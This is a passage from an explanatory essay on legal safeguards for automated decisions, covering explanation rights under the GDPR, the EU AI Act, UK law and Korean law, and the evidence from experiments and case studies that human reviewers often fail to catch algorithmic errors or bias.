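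Korea's privacy law may help her more. It lets people object to a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, but she would first have to learn that the decision was automated.

If the employer had built the software itself, it could make the same argument as Kang's bank, that it offers jobs and not AI. If a court agreed, nobody would owe any of the five duties for the software that rejected her.

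## The view that some safeguards are owed whatever the risk level

In the Seoul example, the provider owed its explanations to the employer, and the applicant who scored 41 had no claim to one under the AI Basic Act. On a rights-based view, anyone who loses or is refused a job or a benefit because of software should get reasons and a way to challenge the decision, however the company or the government has rated the system's risk.

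The objection to relying on a rating is that it averages over people. In the earlier example, the software wrongly rejected 15 of the 60 applicants who deserved an interview. Suppose the provider improves it until it wrongly rejects only one. The risk is now much lower, and a sensible rating would be too. But that applicant still loses an interview she deserved, just as each of the 15 did. If her country ties explanations and human review to the rating, the lower rating may also mean that she gets neither, which would leave her less able to prove the mistake than the original 15 were.

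A practical argument also supports this view. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see the reasons for a decision can't detect an error or discrimination in it. Their complaints also help to check whether the system's risk rating is right. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), to track how often reviewers change automated decisions that people challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. An employer that gives no reasons will get few challenges, and may take the lack of challenges as proof that its low risk rating was right.

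The laws behind this view do have a threshold, since they mostly cover decisions with a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. A bad film recommendation doesn't qualify. A defender of risk ratings could fairly call this a severity test, but it leaves out probability, so an employer can't avoid the safeguards by showing that its software is usually right. The threshold also depends on who is affected. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that, in the ICO's draft, the same decision may be significant for a child or a vulnerable person and not for others. An organisation that can't tell these cases apart should apply the safeguards to all of them.

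### Scaling the delivery of a safeguard

On this view, risk can affect how an organisation delivers a safeguard, but not whether it offers one. The ICO lets the format, detail and scope of an explanation vary with the decision, the system and the person. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found, while two sentences might be enough for someone refused a small store credit. Canada, by contrast, requires individual reasons only from Level II, so a system with a low enough score doesn't have to provide them.

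The ICO also says the way people put their case should depend on how far they can reverse or mitigate the effects within a certain time. For the hiring software, this is a reason to provide a channel fast enough to work before the employer fills the post.

### What the GDPR gives individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

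The employer in Lyon would have trouble relying on any of the three exceptions. A recruiter could read the 300 rejected applications in ten hours, so full automation hardly seems necessary. Consent means little if refusing it ends the application. Even if the contract or consent exception applies, the employer must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require the employer to tell her about the automated decision and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

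In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider reform of digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise between national governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### A €10 phone contract

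An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court records, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK had a right to an explanation, even though most people would consider the harm minor and PDPC's matrix would probably allow light safeguards for it.

The company told her that it had given some socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down for poor credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company gave her no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK went back to court.

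That court's expert thought she needed to see her data, the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual, the kind of explanation that PDPC recommends.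 If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described, it must explain the difference.

The company had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that an organisation which thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule normally refusing access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

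The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna because the Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute. Few people would fight that long over €10 a month, so the ruling will help most where companies follow it without being sued.

### Two letters to the rejected applicant

Suppose the software in Lyon uses three factors. Each year of relevant experience earns 5 points, up to 40. Each year of supervising staff earns 15, up to 30. The test result out of 100, multiplied by 0.3, adds up to 30 more. The employer rejects anyone below 55. The applicant has four years of experience and scored 70 in the test, and the software recorded no supervisory experience:

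(4 × 5) + (0 × 15) + (70 × 0.3) = 41.

The employer might write: "Our AI system assessed your CV and test fairly, giving equal weight to all relevant factors. You scored 41 and the pass mark was 55. The method is confidential." This would almost certainly fail the Court's test. The explanation omits which facts from her CV the software used and how they produced a 41, and the claim about equal weight is false. The employer also can't decide for itself that confidentiality excuses it from explaining more. Attaching the provider's technical manual would not make the explanation adequate.

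A letter like this would probably pass: "Software rejected your application and nobody read it. The software used your four years of relevant experience, your test result of 70 and its record that you had no supervisory experience. The lack of supervisory experience counted most against you. With one year of supervisory experience, you would have scored 56 and passed. If any of this is wrong, you can reply to this email and a recruiter will review your application."

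The second letter gives her something to contest. She ran a team for two years, but the software missed this because her CV calls the job "shift lead". With those two years included, she would have scored 71.

A different counterfactual could have hidden the mistake. Three more years of relevant experience would also have taken her to 56. If the employer had told her only that, the explanation would have been true, but she would have thought she was too junior. Employers that use counterfactuals should therefore also list the data the software relied on. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data an organisation used supports this.

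### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right to an explanation covers automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant in the top 100 whom the recruiter considers and turns down. Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help her. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter might have to tell the applicant that the software ranked her 97th and that he read her CV with that in mind.

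This right still depends on a risk category. Someone harmed by a decision based on an unlisted system can't use it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes Article 86 but argues that these limits may reduce its practical effect. BEUC is more hopeful and argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also define a good explanation under the AI Act. It wants deployers to send explanations without being asked, which would help applicants who don't know that software ranked them.

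It is unclear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Steptoe explains that the 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so an employer could argue that no listed system is high-risk until December 2027.

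### The UK's four safeguards

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the country's own version of the GDPR. The old rule banned solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation provides four safeguards:

- information about the decision
- a chance to make representations
- human intervention on request
- a way to contest the decision

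An employer in Leeds doesn't need one of the EU's exceptions before it automatically rejects 300 people, but it owes all 300 the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment.

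Under the ICO's draft, the employer must explain the applicant's actual outcome rather than just repeat its privacy notice, and should tell her at the same time how to challenge it. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, suitable training, and access to the original data and any new evidence. Checking a random sample of rejections doesn't count as human intervention, because the applicant has to be able to start the review herself.

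The employer must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex, which may be too late for a job applicant. An employer that fills the post after three weeks and replies after four has met the deadline, but the post is no longer open, even if the applicant's request succeeds.

Ministers can add to the four safeguards through regulations that Parliament approves, but those regulations can't amend the article that sets out the safeguards. But ministers can also specify which decisions count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they specified that a certain kind of rejection was not significant, people who received it would lose all four safeguards. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

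### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, combines both approaches in its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty requires governments to graduate their measures according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also requires adequate transparency and oversight for AI systems in general, adapted to the context and the risk. A government can set lighter requirements for low-risk systems, but it can't exempt them from its transparency and oversight rules just because the risk is low. The treaty covers remedies in a separate chapter from risk management.

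The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not Singapore, Australia or South Korea. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so all three are still missing.

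Even once the treaty is in force, it might change little for a rejected applicant. Governments can either apply its principles directly to companies or deal with companies by other suitable means. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have not started yet.

### Cost and gaming

One objection to the rights-based view is that giving everyone reasons and a review costs too much. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. That comes to about £4.9 million across the roughly 44,000 UK businesses it estimates use automated decisions. Answering people's requests will probably cost more than reading the guidance.

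In the hiring case, the time spent on reviews depends on how many rejected applicants ask for one. If 30 of the 300 ask and each review takes 15 minutes, the recruiter spends seven and a half hours on reviews, less than the ten hours needed to read all 300 applications. If 150 ask, the reviews take 37.5 hours, and the employer would have saved time by reading every application before rejecting anyone. The ICO says unclear explanations lead people to use their other rights unnecessarily, so a letter that explains the rejection well may save more time than it takes to write. The Commission's 2025 proposal would also let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*.

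Another worry is that applicants will game the scores. If they learn that a year of supervising staff is worth 15 points, some will invent one, but they could already do that after reading the job advert, and the employer can check references. The problem is worse if scores depend on something with no real link to the job, such as a particular keyword, because people can then raise their scores without becoming better candidates. The employer should then fix the model, since it was probably already choosing the wrong people.

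The objection that people will game the system is stronger in crime detection, where an explanation could teach someone how to avoid being caught. The Data (Use and Access) Act sensibly lets the police withhold safeguards, including the explanation, where this is needed for purposes such as protecting an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

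### Trade secrets and models that nobody can explain

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling addresses the law on trade secrets but leaves employers with a practical problem. An employer whose contract gives it no right to see the provider's formula may be unable to write the second letter, or to give an authority the material needed to weigh the trade secret. It would have to secure that right before buying the software. There is also often less to keep secret than the provider suggests. The second letter doesn't reveal the formula, although someone with enough such letters could work out much of a formula this simple.

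The hardest case for the rights-based view is a model whose outputs nobody can faithfully explain. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article on the AI Act, notes that scholars doubt how well the right works in practice, partly because complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand. If the employer invented a plausible reason, that could be worse than giving none, because the applicant would contest the wrong thing.

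Counterfactuals help somewhat, even with a large neural network. The employer can change one fact in the CV, run the model again and report the new score truthfully without knowing how the model works inside. But the score may depend on how the change is worded. If "supervised a team" scores 56 and "led a team" scores 52, the employer can't honestly tell the applicant that a year of supervisory experience would have been enough.

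The Court said that complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from its duty to explain. It did not say that an organisation must stop using a model it can't explain, but that seems to follow for solely automated decisions, since the employer would otherwise break the duty with every rejection. That would be a real loss if the opaque model made far fewer mistakes than the simple one. The employer could keep the model as an aid and have a recruiter make each decision and give her own reasons. The applicant would then depend on the recruiter to reach those reasons herself, even though she could see the software's ranking.

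## The view that human oversight is relied on too much, and the experiments that test it

Having a recruiter make every decision protects applicants only if she notices when the software's ranking is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight, such as Canada's and the EU's, rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms well, which lawmakers have rarely checked.

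### What the policies ask of people

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and many of these concern American tools that predict reoffending or child neglect. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input but set no standard for judging whether the input is meaningful.

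Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular prediction or decision. His criticism does not cover a parliamentary inquiry or a manager's power to retire a system.

Rules on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add an official who approves whatever the software recommends. They also don't cover many of the most disputed systems, such as those used in criminal courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already.

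### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges tend to err in the other direction. They frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore improve the police's decisions but worsen the judges'. Green counts the judges' overrides as harmful, though a judge who detains someone may be weighing a fact that the score omits.

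Green also doubts the usual remedies. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. If the ranking software picks better candidates than the recruiter, she may not be able to find its mistakes by reading the same CVs.

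This last argument is a little too strong. A reviewer can be worse than the software on average and still have relevant knowledge that the software lacks. The recruiter may know that a "shift lead" supervises staff, which the software in Lyon missed, and she can correct that error without being good at ranking 400 people.

### False comfort and misplaced blame

Green's second complaint is that a requirement for human oversight can make a bad system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that changes no sentences is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence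 them.

Requiring human oversight can also shift blame to the person nearest the mistake. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them that system.

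Austria's public employment service praises the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but answers critics by calling it only a "second opinion". A provider of hiring software could similarly advertise that its product ranks applicants better than human recruiters do, then point out that a recruiter approved the decision when a good applicant is rejected.

### Green's alternative

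Green would make an agency justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using either in a high-stakes decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly alone. Too much human involvement might make the results worse.
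- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, officials should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to test how people and the algorithm work together wherever it plans to combine them. It could start with lay people in a laboratory, move on to practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. Before using the algorithm, the agency would have to publish its report and get approval from the public or a democratic body. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

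He found no existing policy that required such tests before launch. The change would matter in Canada, where a department can meet the Level III rule by having an official make each decision, even if the official catches no mistakes. It would be harder to apply to the employer in Lyon, which doesn't answer to a city council, but a regulator could still require the provider to publish the test results.

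Experiments on how well reviewers perform can't settle part of Green's case. He thinks some systems would remain unjust even if they were accurate and people oversaw them perfectly, because they expand surveillance or entrench inequality.

### Twelve flawed assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has since reached similar conclusions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight and gives a counterexample to each.

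| Flawed assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
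| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's rating of suspects |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers had no power to change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job-centre managers discouraged or banned overrides |
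| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Doctors lacked time to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
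| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for issuing debt notices |

The Polish and Australian examples are the most useful for public administration. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some managers feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer produced debt notices by comparing tax and welfare records, and staff were supposed to check them. Management wanted volume, and many staff processed the notices without reviewing them properly.

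In both cases the reviewers worked under conditions in which almost anyone would have failed. Those conditions are a reason to distrust the organisations' claims of oversight, but the failures don't show that a well-supported reviewer would fail too. We also can't estimate how often oversight works from a list of failures.

The EDPS still treats human review as one safeguard among several. It says that a reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

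Newer evidence from public administration consists largely of case studies and hazard analyses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers, and its assurance to citizens that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may assume that the tool simply applies the law. This is a plausible way for oversight to fail, but the researchers did not measure how often caseworkers defer to the tool.

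### One reviewer and 1,000 decisions

Suppose the hiring software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors, so she corrects 20. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors:

50 − 20 + 19 = 49.

A reviewer checks 1,000 cases and cuts the error rate from 5% to 4.9%. The improvement is small even though she seems careful, leaving 98% of the correct decisions alone. There are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so wrongly changing 2% of them offsets most of the errors she corrects. At that rate, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors to lower the error rate at all.

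Whether the same reviewer reduces the number of errors depends on how accurate the software is. If it got 20% of 1,000 decisions wrong, she would correct 80 errors and add 16, reducing the total from 200 to 136. If the provider cut the error rate to 2.5%, she would correct 10 errors and add about 20, raising the total from 25 to about 35.

Some errors are worse than others, though. If all 1,000 decisions were rejections, her 20 corrections and 19 mistakes would give interviews to 20 applicants who deserved one and 19 who didn't. An employer that can add interviews loses some hours of staff time, which seems worth it. If the number of interviews is fixed, each of the 39 takes another applicant's place.

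The total also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 30 women and 20 men. A reviewer who corrects the rejections of 12 women and 8 men is as accurate as one who corrects those of 2 women and 18 men, but after the second reviewer, 28 of the 30 people still wrongly rejected are women.

Rare failures barely affect the overall error rate. If the software gives a score of zero to any CV in an unusual file format, and this happens to one applicant in 1,000, missing these errors raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A manager who checks 100 decisions at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Accuracy, fairness and the detection of rare failures therefore need separate tests.

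### Accuracy

Most experiments measure average performance, and on that measure a human with AI usually does better than a human alone. The best-known summary of the earlier evidence, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

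When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

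In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The results also mix accuracy with measures such as speed and creative quality, and vary widely between experiments.

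Based on these findings, an employer whose recruiters now read every CV unaided would probably choose better candidates if it gave them good software. But if the software already outperforms the recruiters, letting them overrule it freely might lead to worse choices.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians make a total of 736 decisions on dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change the first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They did far better than the reviewer in the calculation, but they also started from a much higher error rate, which left more for the AI to correct.

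### Fairness

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether professionals stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers gave 460 participants no AI, 474 a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or taken part in a lending game. The applicants' results determined how much the professionals earned.

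The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they favoured women over men. They showed no gender bias with the fair AI, but discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Automation bias alone doesn't explain this. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though they would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms. The professionals often went against the AI's grades, but the discriminatory AI still changed which applicants they chose.

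The researchers had also told participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning did not prevent discrimination, so the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for may not be enough either. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination.

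The experiment is a limited guide to hiring, because participants earned a few euros for picking people who were good at sums and no real applicant lost a job. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, however, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. That could weaken oversight in a real office, where the company's interests matter more.

An American experiment found that people followed AI more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, recruited online, to screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified.

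For well-paid jobs, the predicted chance that participants would favour white candidates was 49% without AI. It rose to 75% when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates and to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates. When the AI recommended only candidates from the other group, the chance fell to 9%. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices.

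Because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, following the biased AI barely reduced accuracy. An employer that measured only how well its hires performed would have seen no problem. Participants may also have followed the AI more than people would in practice, because with such similar candidates they had little reason to reject its advice in any single case.

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Both experiments suggest that this review would leave much of a tool's bias uncorrected.

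### Detection of rare failures

Average accuracy can rise while reviewers become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

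Experience helped, but even the very experienced group failed on more than half of the wrong suggestions. The system was wrong often, 12 times in 40, so this study can't show whether reviewers do worse when mistakes are less common. They might, because they get used to the system being right.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did better overall. When they had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own 64.6% of the time. They resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of its sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and it bears on the advice to make systems explain themselves, because a convincing reference helps a reviewer accept good advice but also makes bad advice harder to spot.

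A low overall rate of harm can hide the same weakness. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, pathologists adopted an AI error that could have harmed the patient. That is 0.2% of all observations and 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital could reasonably accept the 0.2% rate, given how often the AI helped, but it would still need to know the 10% rate to judge its reviewers.

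Wilson and colleagues unintentionally measured something similar in hiring. They included the unqualified candidate partly to check whether participants were paying attention, and the AI never recommended this person. Participants still chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). The researchers excluded those rounds, so their findings on bias come only from the more attentive reviews.

### The defenders' reply

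Defenders of human oversight can fairly object that experiments have mostly shown that people don't check carefully when they have no reason to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work.

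The objection is strong against Wilson and colleagues' experiment. It is weaker against the mammogram study, in which radiologists did something close to their own job, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which the participants were professionals whose pay depended on their choices. Oversight has also worked in practice, as in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation cited by Green found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. If oversight works in some places, lawmakers could keep it and require the designs that make it work.

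One safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that the AI can't shape their first impression. Green, a critic of oversight rules, cites experiments in which this improved results. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians also answered first, but many still gave up a right answer when the AI's sources looked good.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial of doctors who used AI for a first or a second opinion on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither was shown to beat the AI alone. Recording a reviewer's independent answer is still useful because it leaves evidence of whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the AI.

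The planted-error test could be used to check compliance with Article 14, but employers can also run it during ordinary work by adding fictional applicants over several months. They would then learn how often the recruiter catches errors, which ordinary work alone would never reveal. There is little evidence that planted errors also make reviewers more alert. Wilson and colleagues included an unqualified candidate in their experiment, which is a close parallel, but they did so to measure attention, not to improve it. Recruiters might also learn to recognise the fictional applicants and miss subtler mistakes.

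**Lower caseloads.** Reviewing 1,000 rejections takes a recruiter three hours and 20 minutes at 12 seconds each, and more than 33 hours at two minutes each. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. The Polish advisers' workload also suggests that reviewers need more time. None of the hiring or medical experiments described here varied the caseload alone, so an employer can't tell from them how many more errors the extra 30 hours would catch. If the recruiter's catch rate rose from 40% to 70%, with no more false alarms, she would remove 35 errors instead of 20 and still add 19, so the net gain would rise from one to 16.

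The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked to be told whether their decisions had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Practice alone may not teach them when to do so. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

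Feedback is especially hard to get in hiring, because employers rarely find out when they have wrongly rejected someone. An employer could catch some of these mistakes by interviewing 20 randomly chosen rejected applicants each month, which would also give those applicants a second chance.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made simulated parole decisions, some alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias with the display than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without the display was only marginal. Because the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, the result doesn't show that such a display helps people resist a biased AI.

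An organisation can give a reviewer the part of a decision that people do better, instead of asking her to repeat the whole decision. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is a correlation. In the hiring case, the recruiter could check whether the software had read each CV correctly instead of second-guessing its ranking. She would then look directly for mistakes like the missing two years as a shift lead, and would have fewer opportunities to overturn correct scores.

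## Whether a human reviewer should take a system out of the rules

Several laws drop some or all of their duties when an organisation has a human reviewer, although experiments give little reason to assume that the reviewer will catch a system's mistakes. In South Korea, a provider of high-impact AI must arrange for people to supervise it. But if a person already reviews the output properly and makes the final decision, the system is generally not high-impact, and the provider does not have to arrange supervision or meet the Act's other four duties.

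According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, UK data protection law distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement is the part people play in making a decision, and it helps determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Human intervention is the review someone can request after a solely automated decision.

Suppose three employers each use the ranking software on 400 applicants, and each time it puts 300 of them on a rejection list.

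- Anna looks at the 300 names and clicks "confirm" after 30 seconds.
- Ben reads the 300 rejected applications for two minutes each, with the scores in view, and can rescue anyone. The top 100 go straight to a telephone interview, and nobody reads their applications first.
- Clara reads all 400 applications for two minutes each and records whom she would interview. Only then does she see the scores and make her final decision.

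Ben's review takes ten hours and Clara's takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. All three employers could truthfully say that a person approved every rejection.

### South Korea: the reviewer decides the category

According to Eichen's account of the ministry's guidelines, the reviewer must have proper authority, review the output substantively and make the final decision. A system is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision relies substantively on the AI's output. Review is one of several factors, but it is not considered for medical devices because their status follows from a separate classification law.

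Clara's review would generally keep the software out of the high-impact category, and Anna's would not. Ben's case is unclear because he reviews the rejections properly, but the software alone picks the 100 people who go forward.

The provider classifies the software before supplying it, but the review takes place later, in the employer's office. A provider might sell the same product to Anna's employer and to Clara's. It can require in both contracts that a recruiter review every application, but it can't see whether Anna does. Her employer could easily see that, but on the ministry's reading the employer is only a "user" and has no duties under the Act.

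### The EU AI Act: the task decides

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task, which in hiring might look like this:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format
- improving work that a person has finished, such as tidying the wording of a recruiter's interview notes
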